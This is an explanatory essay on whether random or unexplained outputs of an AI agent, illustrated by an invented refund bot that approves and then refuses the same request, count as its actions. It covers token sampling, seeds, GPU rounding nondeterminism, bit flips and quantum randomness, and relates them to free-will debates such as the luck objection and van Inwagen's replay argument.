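# Can random or inexplicable outputs of an AI system count as its own actions?

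## What do random, uncaused, inexplicable and free mean?

AI systems sometimes give different outputs for the same input, and the people who build them often cannot explain a particular output. Such outputs raise the question of whether the system did something or something merely happened in it. The same question arises for people, since a sneeze and a shout can both wake a baby, but only the shout is something a person does in the full sense.

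In an invented example, a retailer handles refunds with an AI agent, a language model that can read the order records and has permission to pay out money. Two days after the return period ends, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. The agent approves the request, but the payment system times out. The retailer's software submits the request again as a fresh run, and this time the agent refuses. The request, the order record and the refund policy are word for word the same in both runs. The engineers read the logs and cannot say why the two runs ended differently.

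People describe the refusal as random, uncaused, inexplicable or freely chosen. Writers on free will have long conflated these words. Paul Russell set out a familiar dilemma in 1995. On one side of it, "if the action was not caused, then it is inexplicable and random", so nobody can attribute it to the agent. *Free will is compatible with randomness* (Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016) quotes the passage as typical of its kind. Each step of the argument can fail, whether from uncaused to inexplicable, from uncaused to random, or from there to having no author.

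### Determined, undetermined, uncaused

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as true if and only if, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix the way things go thereafter. "The way things are" refers to the complete state of the world. Suppose Mary stays outside longer on a clear night because a bright blue star catches her eye. A full description of the solar system a month earlier would not have settled that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system.

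The definition also works for a single system, which is deterministic if its complete state and its inputs fix its output. If the refund agent is deterministic, its state or inputs must have differed between the two runs, even though the request was the same. Like the description of the solar system, the engineers' logs may be incomplete. They cover the request, the order and the policy, but may leave out what made the difference, such as the seed (the starting number from which a computer generates its supposedly random draws).

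An outcome is undetermined when the complete state and the laws leave more than one outcome possible. Calling an outcome uncaused is a much stronger claim, because a cause can make its effect probable without guaranteeing it. If a lump of uranium sets off a radiation alarm, the uranium caused the alarm, even if nothing determined that the alarm would sound in that particular minute. The New World Encyclopedia uses the term "causal indeterminism" for the general view that past events cause later ones, but not deterministically.

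According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, some theorists hold that actions begin with uncaused mental acts of the will. The refund refusal doesn't fit this account because its causes included the customer's request, the numbers the model learned in training and the processor that did the arithmetic.

Having causes also doesn't count against being an action. In an example from *Causal Determinism*, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he feels a bit thirsty and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. Those causes look like his reasons. Determinism troubles people because it makes a different claim, that the state of the world in 1900 together with the laws of nature already entailed the trip to the fridge.

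### Random processes and random products

"Random" can describe a process or a product, a distinction the philosopher Antony Eagle draws in *Probability and Randomness*. A random process involves genuine chance, while a random product is a disorderly, irregular series of outcomes, whatever produced it.

When a fair coin is tossed 100 times, a run of 100 heads does not look random, but a patternless mixture of heads and tails does. Each of those exact sequences had the same probability, 1/2<sup>100</sup>, so the difference in how they look comes from the sequences, not the process that produced them. Chance, however, is a property of the process. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin placed heads up on a table and a coin that lands heads after a toss. Both show the same face, but only the toss was a matter of chance.

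A chance process can produce a largely predictable record. If someone rolls two dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else, the process is pure chance (if dice rolls are), but anyone who always bets on 0 will win about 35 times in 36. Eagle defines "random process" more narrowly, in a way that matters for agents. He reserves the term for processes with at least some outcomes that are purely a matter of chance, so that a probabilistic law adequately explains them. Chance plays some part when a skilled player catches a ball, since the player might have dropped it, but the catch doesn't meet Eagle's definition because the player's skill is part of the explanation.

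Mathematicians have defined randomness as a kind of disorder, without referring to chance. One definition, which Richard von Mises proposed and Alonzo Church later made more precise, is based on betting systems. Take an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a rule that a computer could follow, which uses only the earlier outcomes to decide whether to bet on the next one. The sequence is random if, for every such rule that keeps betting forever, the long-run frequency of 1s among the outcomes it selects is the same as in the whole sequence. This means that no betting system does better than the overall odds. Another definition is based on the length of descriptions. The philosopher Thomas Icard writes that an object is random "to the extent that it has no short description". A run of a hundred heads is far from random in this sense because "a hundred heads" fully describes it, while a typical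 sequence of a hundred tosses can't be described much more briefly than by listing them.

Computers mostly imitate randomness with pseudorandom sequences, which come from a deterministic procedure but pass statistical tests for randomness. These sequences have an underlying pattern that no efficient method can detect. Calude and his co-authors conclude that randomness in the product sense does not need indeterminism, since coin tosses and software both produce it. An undetermined process also need not produce a disorderly result.

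They go further and doubt that process randomness is a useful idea, since it has no mathematical formalisation and people can check it only through a theory or by examining the products. That seems hasty. *Chance versus Randomness* treats the probabilities of quantum mechanics as strong candidates for real chance, though it acknowledges that physicists disagree about how to interpret the theory. The dispute hardly matters for the refund agent, because engineers can inspect how a computer makes its draws without settling the underlying physics.

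The product sense, though, doesn't help them yet, because one approval and one refusal are too short a series to have or lack a pattern. If the system refused about once in every 36 runs over a thousand further runs, the record would look like a record of double sixes in throws of two dice. They still couldn't tell from it whether the refusals came from chance, a pseudorandom generator or some unnoticed difference in the inputs.

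### Unpredictable and inexplicable

An outcome is unpredictable for a person who cannot work it out beforehand from the information and methods available to her. In principle a coin toss is as predictable as the motion of the planets, but tiny differences at the start change the result, and nobody can measure them precisely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes predictability and determinism as "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic process can be impossible for anyone to predict, while an undetermined one can be predicted fairly reliably if one outcome is much more likely than the rest. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle 2005) proposes defining randomness as a kind of unpredictability. On that definition, the refusal may well have been random for the engineers, but calling it random would leave open how it came about.

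An outcome is inexplicable when a given investigator, with given tools, cannot explain it. With better tools, the investigator may be able to explain the same outcome. Most philosophers accept explanations that cite probabilities, so on their view even a truly random event can have an explanation. If a clerk settles a tie by rolling a die and logs both the rule and the number, anyone who reads the log knows why the winner won, but not why the die showed a four rather than a five.

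### Agency, action and free will

In a very broad sense, anything that changes something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal. That sense is too broad to help with the refund agent. The standard theory in philosophy tries to capture a narrower sense, which ties action to intention. On this theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view.

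Somewhat more neutral definitions are useful for an AI system. Agency is the capacity to act in a goal-directed way under the control of one's own representations of goals and circumstances. An action is something an agent does, rather than something that merely happens in or to it. Noise is variation in output that is not due to any state representing the system's goals or situation. The definition of agency is still demanding. Some philosophers hold that simple organisms are agents even though they represent nothing, and on their view the definition should require less.

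An action can have results that the agent did not intend. For example, you might turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar. On one common view, "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" describe the same event, which is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second, and you did both. So the refusal can be the refund agent's action even if the agent did not represent every consequence of it, but some description of the event must connect with what the agent did represent.

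Free will is a particular kind of control over one's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) divides this control into the ability to do otherwise and being the source of what one does, and philosophers disagree about whether free will requires both. Calude and colleagues require at least two options that are really open in the circumstances, and full control over which one the agent takes. They illustrate the second requirement with a coin flip. A person can intentionally flip a coin, and it may come up heads, but she cannot intentionally get heads, so she cannot freely choose to get heads. Other definitions, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, reserve free will for persons. That would exclude the refund agent unless it is a person, but it would not settle whether the refund agent acts, because free will requires more than agency does.

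Philosophers divide into three main camps over free will and determinism.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Classical compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes held that the opposite of freedom is external constraint. In their view, people act freely when they do what they want and would have done otherwise if they had wanted to.

Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Some libertarians, such as Thomas Reid, add that the person must cause the choice, rather than her desires or other mental states. Critics of libertarianism object that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance and so not under anyone's control (the luck objection).

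Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will, or at least not the kind people would need to deserve praise and blame. Its older form, hard determinism, holds that determinism is true and rules out free will. According to the PhilPapers summary, more recent sceptics think that indeterminism also rules out free will, because it makes action too much a matter of chance.

### Four cases and three questions

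The properties defined so far combine in almost any way.

| Case | Determined? | Random process? | Explained? | Somebody's action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deterministic neural network gives an output that nobody can account for | Yes | No | No | Open |
| A clerk throws a die to settle a tie and logs the rule and the result | Depends on the physics of dice | Yes, if dice involve real chance | Yes | The throw is; getting a four is not something she could intend |
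| A man whose friends can always predict his order chooses the usual dish | Perhaps | No | Yes, by his tastes | Yes, and a free one on many views |
| A radioactive atom decays | No, on orthodox quantum mechanics | Yes | Yes, by a probabilistic law | No |

The network's output is inexplicable but not random, because its state and inputs determine it. An engineer could in principle repeat every multiplication and still be unable to explain, in terms a person can follow, why the network refused. Compatibilists can count the man's choice of his usual dish as free. Libertarians can too, provided that nothing determined it, and his friends' success in predicting it does not show that anything did. Robert Nozick argued that if human actions were random in the way the decay of uranium 238 is, being undetermined would not be enough to make people responsible for them. Lack of determination therefore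 does not make an event an action.

That leaves the refusal itself, about which the customer, the engineers and the retailer's lawyer may each be asking something different.

The engineers want to know what produced the output. This is a causal question, and a complete answer would include the request, the model, the hardware and whatever differed between the runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. The distinction is sound, since a storm can be causally responsible for a flooded cellar without being morally responsible for it.

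Whether the refusal was the system's own action is a question of attribution. When a loose wire makes a card terminal decline a payment, nobody attributes the refusal to the terminal as something it chose. Attribution in this sense requires less than the moral notions of attributability and accountability. Philosophers call a person responsible in the sense of attributability when her conduct makes it fitting to judge her virtues or vices, and accountable when she deserves praise or blame for it. The refund agent could have refused the request, in the plain sense of having done it, without having virtues or vices or deserving praise or blame.

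The lawyer wants to know who is liable, meaning who has to compensate the customer for the loss. The retailer might owe the money whether a faulty terminal had blocked the refund, which would involve no action, or a human clerk had turned the customer away on purpose.

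## Where does the randomness in AI outputs come from?

A language model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). At each step, software computes the probability of every possible next token, then usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. This random choice is the best-known reason two runs differ. Runs can also differ because of rounding errors, hardware faults or small changes in the text the model receives.

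### One step of text generation

The model starts from the context, which for the refund agent includes the retailer's instructions, the customer's message, the order record and whatever the agent has written so far. It turns this into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each comparison gives a score, or logit. Scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For each token, it computes exp(score / T), where T is the temperature, and divides the result by the sum of these values over all tokens.

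Suppose the refund agent's next token will be either "approve" or "refuse", with scores of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, exp(1) is about 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, so "approve" has a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 73.1%, and "refuse" has a probability of 26.9%.

To choose between "approve" and "refuse", the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. If "approve" comes first in the vocabulary, it takes the stretch from 0 to 0.731, and "refuse" takes the rest. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.41 gives "approve", and 0.80 gives "refuse". If "refuse" came first, its stretch would run from 0 to 0.269, and the same draw of 0.80 would give "approve". The probabilities depend on what the customer wrote and what the policy allows, but the order of the vocabulary and the number drawn do not.

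Lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores count as 2 and 0, so "approve" rises to 88.1% and the draw of 0.80 falls within its range. The customer now gets her money, even though the request, the model and the draw are the same as before.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, gives the example of a support agent that can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The probability of a denial rises from 1.9% at a temperature of 1 to 7.9% at a temperature of 2.

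Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the support example at a temperature of 1, setting k to 2 leaves only looking up the order and escalating. Setting p to 0.9 leaves three options, because the two most probable add up to only 83.9%. Either way, the agent can't deny the request at this step.

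These cut-offs exist because softmax gives every token some probability, including tokens that make no sense in the context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls these improbable tokens the distribution's "unreliable tail". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p because the number of plausible tokens varies between steps, from one to about a thousand, so no single fixed k suits every step. For the refund agent, a top-p of 0.7 would rule out the refusal, since "approve" alone has a probability of 73.1%. A setting that an engineer chose for other reasons may therefore determine whether a refusal is possible.

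The software then adds the chosen token to the context before the next step begins. If the agent writes out its reasons before it decides, each word of those reasons affects the scores for "approve" and "refuse", so an early difference can change the whole answer. In an agent, other software also treats the finished text as a command, such as to pay out or escalate a case, so a difference of a few tokens can change what happens to the customer's money. The result of the command goes back into the context.

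A standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Random outputs therefore don't mean that the network explores random lines of thought. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of the network, but engineers normally disable this when the model is in use.

### What a seed fixes

The draws usually come from a pseudorandom generator that starts from a seed. Two copies of a model that start with the same context, settings and seed compute the same probabilities, receive the same draw and choose the same token. Their contexts and generator states then still match, so they choose the same next token too, and so on for the rest of the output. With the seed fixed, the refund agent therefore gives the same output every time, as long as the computation of the scores is repeatable.

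The draw still influences the output when the seed is fixed. If the retailer reused one seed for all customers, and the decision always came at the same step, every customer might get the draw of 0.80. The agent would then approve exactly the requests where the probability of "approve" was above 80%. It would appear to apply a strict standard, although the 80% threshold came from an arbitrary seed.

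Seeds can also fail to reproduce an output because the generator must supply the same draws in the same order, which is hard to guarantee when a server handles many requests at once. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. SGLang computes random-looking noise for each request from that request's own seed, adds the noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total.

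If the retailer's software gave the retry a new seed, that alone could explain why the first run approved the refund and the second refused it.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. The refund agent should then approve the request every time. In practice, outputs still vary because the scores themselves can change slightly between runs.

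Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number after 1 that this format can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

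Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the way a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most language models, schedules its parallel threads. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputed this. The AI company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits each time. But when it processed one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

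A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces and combine them at the end. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so other people's requests can change the order in which the computer adds the numbers for yours.

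To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It collected 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the calculations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

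Removing the suspected cause removed the variation, which is strong evidence that it was responsible. But the lab reports only one prompt and one model, and both birthplaces are correct, so the result doesn't show how often such differences matter. Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences more broadly by running four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied between configurations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared for that model on that test.

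Rounding matters most when two tokens nearly tie. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The refund agent's scores of 1 and 0 are much further apart, so rounding at that step is unlikely to reverse them. But if two tokens nearly tied earlier, perhaps over whether to mention the crack or the date first, rounding could give the two runs different contexts and therefore different scores.

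### Making the computation repeatable

Engineers can remove most of this variation if they accept slower software. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the lab's work. vLLM, a similar program, also has a deterministic mode.

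Making one request's answer repeatable can slow down everyone who shares the server. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, and discards everything after the first mismatch. It produced 911 tokens per second in the same test. A retailer could therefore require repeatable computation for refund decisions with little slowdown for other chats.

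Repeatability on one machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two implementations can each be deterministic and still produce different results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Those layers then gave identical bits on three types of GPU in all seven test cases.

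Cooper and colleagues also traced some variation to the current date, which one model's standard template inserted into its hidden instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text, and the hardware appeared to have caused the differences in its outputs. The date change accounted for a difference of up to 37.6% in how many prompts diverged between GPUs. The retailer's engineers should check for this early, since a retry just after midnight could contain a different date even if the request, order and policy were the same.

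In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define a system as repeatable if two runs with the same model, set-up, prompt and initial sampler state produce exactly the same scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four configurations they tried produced mismatched scores under every kind of variation. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text, but they show that a "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

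*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a tractable engineering problem". Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic output as a goal, accepts that engineers can eliminate many of these sources, though with drawbacks. Rounding is therefore no reason to think that a model's output is undetermined.

### Hardware faults

Hardware errors sometimes corrupt a model's computation. A particle strike, a voltage fluctuation or an ageing component can flip a single bit in memory or during a calculation. If the flip changed the score for "approve" from 1 to −1, the probability of approval would fall from 73.1% to 26.9%, and the agent would refuse even at temperature zero.

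*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses "silent data corruption" to mean faults that produce wrong results without any warning from the hardware, and notes that even rare faults matter in very large groups of GPUs. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in GPU instructions while small models were running. Some flips had no effect, some crashed the program, and others silently changed the output.

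Random memory errors can corrupt a model's answers without making them look faulty. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated random bit flips in the stored parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters. At high error rates, the models produced gibberish. At the lowest rates, the damaged answers were mostly grammatical but contained contradictions or wrong deductions. The paper gives a typical rate of one error in every 100 billion to 1 trillion bits for error-protected memory in data centres. At that rate, a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would contain, on average, about one flipped bit at most. The experiments did not measure how often bit flips change answers in commercial services.

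A temporary fault may also be gone by the time the engineers rerun the request. The same inputs that led to the refusal could then produce an approval, with nothing left in the machine to explain the difference.

### Physical random number generators

A physical random number generator gets its numbers by measuring a physical process instead of computing them from a seed. According to *A Programmable True Random Number Generator Using Commercial Quantum Computers* (2023), the process is often quantum-mechanical. For example, a generator can detect whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. In orthodox quantum mechanics, nothing determines which of these happens.

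Language models can use quantum random numbers for their draws. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) notes that engineers can replace the pseudorandom generator with a quantum one at the sampling step, so that nobody can predict or reproduce the draws by computation. The rest of the mechanism stays the same, so if a pseudorandom draw of 0.80 leads to a refusal, a quantum draw of 0.80 does too.

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes a system that stores quantum random numbers in advance and reads one for each token. In such a system, the 0.80 may have been in memory for a week before the kettle arrived. The machine's complete state already includes that number when the customer writes, so her request leads to a determined output even if the original measurement was undetermined.

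Hardware faults may occasionally have an undetermined origin as well, for example when a particle from a decaying atom flips a bit.

### What records would make an output traceable

Each source of variation calls for a different record, and the customer's message and the agent's answer are never enough.

| Source of variation | What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different context | The full text sent to the model, including hidden instructions, dates, retrieved documents and results from other software | Shows whether the two runs really had the same input |
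| Pseudorandom draw | The seed and the generator's state, plus temperature, top-k and top-p | Lets an engineer recompute every draw |
| Rounding | Model and software versions, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch sizes, how the server split the prompt and what stored results it reused | Lets an engineer repeat the additions in the same order |
| Hardware fault | The scores at each step, the machine used and its error reports | Shows where a later replay on a sound machine departs from the original |
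| Physical random number generator | Every number it supplied | Replaces the seed, since no procedure can recreate the numbers |

Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording everything an agent does, including how the software interpreted each output, which commands it carried out and any retries. Such a record would show, for example, that a payment was already marked as pending when the refund agent ran the second time.

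Repeatable computation makes faults much easier to find. *DiFR* (2025) explains that when the model, software and device are fixed and the calculations are deterministic, a checker can run the model again and test whether the results match exactly. A mismatch then points to a fault or to something missing from the records. If the computation isn't repeatable, engineers can't easily tell a flipped bit from ordinary rounding differences.

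If the engineers had complete records, they could replay the refusal token by token, or keep the random draw the same and change the request. They might find that the first run drew the random number 0.41 and the second drew 0.80. That would explain why the runs differed, but not why the model gave "refuse" a probability of 26.9%.

### Could any of these outputs be uncaused?

Every output from these sources has a cause. A pseudorandom draw comes from its seed, a rounding difference comes from the order of addition, and a wrong score comes from a flipped bit. A physical generator may add an event that nothing determined, but that event is then one of the causes of the output. The scores are also a cause, since a draw of 0.80 produces a refusal only because "approve" had a probability below 80%.

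The quantum event itself is the best remaining candidate for something uncaused. But the generator's construction sets the probability of each result, and if a cause need not guarantee its effect, that counts as causing the result. Someone who thinks causes must guarantee their effects could call the photon's path uncaused, but the refusal that followed from it would still have a cause.

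## Is an undetermined choice the agent's own or luck?

If the refund agent took its random numbers from a quantum device, perhaps nothing determined that it would refuse. The refusal might then seem more its own, because the past didn't force it, or less its own, because the device's output settled it. People face the same problem. If earlier events determined someone's choice, the choice seems not to have been up to her. If nothing determined it, it seems to have been a matter of chance, which isn't up to her either.

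In *Thinking about Free Will*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues for the first half of this dilemma with an imaginary prisoner, Alice, who lives in a deterministic world and will stay in her cell. If she could escape, she could bring about a future that doesn't follow from the actual past and laws of nature. Such a future would need a break in the chain of causes, a different past all the way back to the Big Bang, or different laws. Alice can't bring about any of these, so she can't escape.

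Compatibilists reject this argument. Van Inwagen cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 59.1% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 13.7% libertarianism, and 12.3% the view that there is no free will. But he warns that philosophers no longer use these terms consistently.

Libertarians accept the argument, so they need choices that are undetermined without being mere chance. Lara Buchak points out in *Free Acts and Chance* that if a coin flip settles what someone does, her action is no more up to her than if the past had determined it. C. D. Broad believed free action was incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, and therefore self-contradictory. Van Inwagen believes people have free will but can't see how, and calls it a mystery.

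### The luck objection

The luck objection turns the second half of the dilemma into an argument. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, distinguishes five versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives one that compares two possible worlds, meaning two complete ways that things could go:

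1. Someone decides to steal, and until the moment of decision there was a chance that she would decide not to.
2. So there is a possible world with exactly the same past in which, at that moment, she decides not to steal.
3. So nothing about her, or about anything else before the decision, accounts for the difference between the two decisions.
4. If nothing earlier accounts for the difference, it is just a matter of luck.
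5. If the difference is just a matter of luck, she isn't responsible for her decision.

It follows that she isn't responsible for deciding to steal.

Suppose a woman took a wallet from an unattended coat. In another possible world, her counterpart grew up in the same family, has the same debts and had the same thoughts about the coat, but walked past it. Both women did the same things beforehand, so it is hard to see why only one deserves blame. Alfred Mele has discussed this comparison in several works and used it against particular libertarian theories, but he rejects the conclusion that agents are never responsible for undetermined choices.

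### The replay argument

Van Inwagen illustrates the same worry in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). A woman, again called Alice, has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before her choice and lets events run on again, a thousand times.

Van Inwagen expects Alice to lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, and he thinks the proportion will almost certainly settle down as the number of replays grows. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes his example, in which she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand. (The totals are 101 and 1,001, presumably because they include her original choice.) He argues that anyone watching would become convinced that the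 outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. Since that replay starts from exactly the same state as the original occasion, he argues, her original choice was a matter of chance too.

Buchak divides the argument into three claims. The first is that if Alice's choice is undetermined, the ratio of lies to truths would almost certainly settle at a definite number. The second is that if the ratio would settle, lying had a definite objective probability just before she chose, say 30%. (An objective probability belongs to the event itself and doesn't merely reflect someone's ignorance.) The third is that an act with a definite objective probability beforehand isn't free.

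Buchak sees no reason to expect the ratio to settle. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if every trial has the same probability of success. He therefore assumes that Alice's lying has a probability, which is what the replays were supposed to establish. Nothing in the story makes it unlikely that she would lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between roughly 1/11 and 10/11 forever.

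Physics doesn't clearly rule out the view that free choices have no definite probabilities. Buchak cites Alan Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result if someone makes a measurement, but no probability that she will make it. Pruss (2022) adds that even a ratio that did settle would not support van Inwagen's hypothesis. If free choices have no definite probabilities, nobody can say how likely a settled ratio would be, so seeing one doesn't count against the view.

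Buchak's objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but it doesn't explain how Alice controls her choice. A choice with no definite probability isn't obviously more up to her than one with a probability of 30%.

Most of van Inwagen's critics attack the last claim, that a definite probability rules out freedom. Laura Ekstrom argues that "chance" has more than one meaning here. An event may be a matter of chance because earlier events and the laws gave it a probability below 1, or because it happens unpredictably and without purpose. Alice's lie is a matter of chance in the first sense, but only the second would conflict with freedom. She can lie on purpose even if she might have told the truth.

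In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Seth Shabo restates the argument without the word "chance". He imagines a machine that uses quantum events to light either a red or a white lamp with equal probability. When Clara turns the key, it may be up to her that a lamp lights, but it isn't up to her which one.

Scientists have also secretly put a smaller device in Clara's brain. Half the time it works, scrambling the signals in her deliberation and making her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. The other half of the time it fails, and Clara decides through her own deliberation, but by coincidence her two choices are again equally likely. If God replayed a moment when the device failed, she would turn the key in about half the replays, even though nothing beforehand was different. Shabo asks what makes that choice up to her when the colour of the lamp is not.

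Libertarians can answer that Clara's own deliberation produced the choice when the device failed. This difference is a good reason to call the choice her action. Shabo grants that she acts in choosing, but denies that this alone makes it up to her which choice she makes. His argument therefore challenges free will, but not the weaker claim that the choice was something she did, which is all that attribution requires.

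### Uncaused actions

Some libertarians respond to the luck objection by denying that a free action needs a cause. Carl Ginet argues that if earlier events cause an action without determining it, whether it happens is a matter of chance. In his view, an action can be up to the agent even though nothing caused it.

On noncausal theories, an uncaused event can be free only if it is an action. Ginet holds that a basic action has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the agent as if she is directly making it happen. Hugh McCann holds that a basic action is spontaneous and intentional in itself. The decay of an atom has none of these features, so it isn't a free action even if it has no cause. Some noncausal theorists also allow free actions to have causes, as long as the causes don't determine them.

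The main objection is that these features don't guarantee control. Ginet accepts that someone could produce an event with the actish quality by stimulating a person's brain directly, even if the person had no relevant desire or intention. She would feel as if she were acting, but she would hardly seem to be exercising her agency.

Noncausal theories also have trouble explaining what it is to act for a reason. In an example based on Ginet's, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses, and she also wants to wake him for company, though she knows he needs the sleep. According to Ginet, she goes in for the glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends to satisfy that want by going in. But suppose her wish to wake him caused her to go in, and her wish for the glasses played no part. Critics conclude that she didn't go in for the glasses, whatever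 she intended. They seem right, because if a reason has no effect on what she does, it looks like a justification she attached to it.

If free actions must be uncaused, people rarely act freely. The Stanford entry describes Tony, who goes to buy chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. He wouldn't have gone without her request, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request looks like a cause of his trip, and most everyday actions have causes like this.

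### Reasons that cause without determining

Event-causal libertarians keep the ordinary idea that a person's reasons cause her actions, but add that the reasons don't determine what she does. Suppose Elena has strong reasons to take a job and weaker reasons to turn it down. On the simplest such theory, her recognition of the strong reasons causes her to accept, although until she decides there is a chance that she won't.

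Christopher Franklin uses this idea to answer the luck objection. He argues that the reasons the thief has before her decision account for her choice, whichever way she decides. She wanted money, and that desire raised the probability that she would steal and caused her decision. If she had decided not to steal, her desire to do right would have caused that decision instead.

The best objection is that she had both desires in both worlds. Her desire for money explains why she stole, but her counterpart who walked past wanted money just as much, so the desire doesn't seem to explain why she stole rather than walking past. Franklin's supporters think a cause that raised the probability of one choice is enough to explain this contrast. Even if they are wrong, Franklin has shown that an undetermined decision can come from the agent's reasons, which is a large part of what makes it her action.

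Mark Balaguer, in *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), concentrates on torn decisions, in which someone's reasons for two options seem about equally good and she chooses without settling which are better. He argues that if nothing determines which option she picks, nothing outside her conscious choice settles it, so indeterminism gives her control by keeping other influences out. Critics can reply that nothing outside the quantum event settles whether Shabo's red lamp or his white one lights, yet nobody controls the colour. Since the absence of other influences can't supply control, Balaguer needs the conscious choice itself to supply it.

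Mele answers that people gradually shape the odds of their own choices. Elena may be responsible for the present chance that she will act against her better judgement, because her past decisions gave her the habits and desires behind it. Her earliest decisions are harder to account for this way, because she hadn't yet shaped her odds when she made them. Mele replies that small children have only a little responsibility, and that chance threatens that less seriously. If a young boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, it would be odd to give him no credit just because he might have snatched it.

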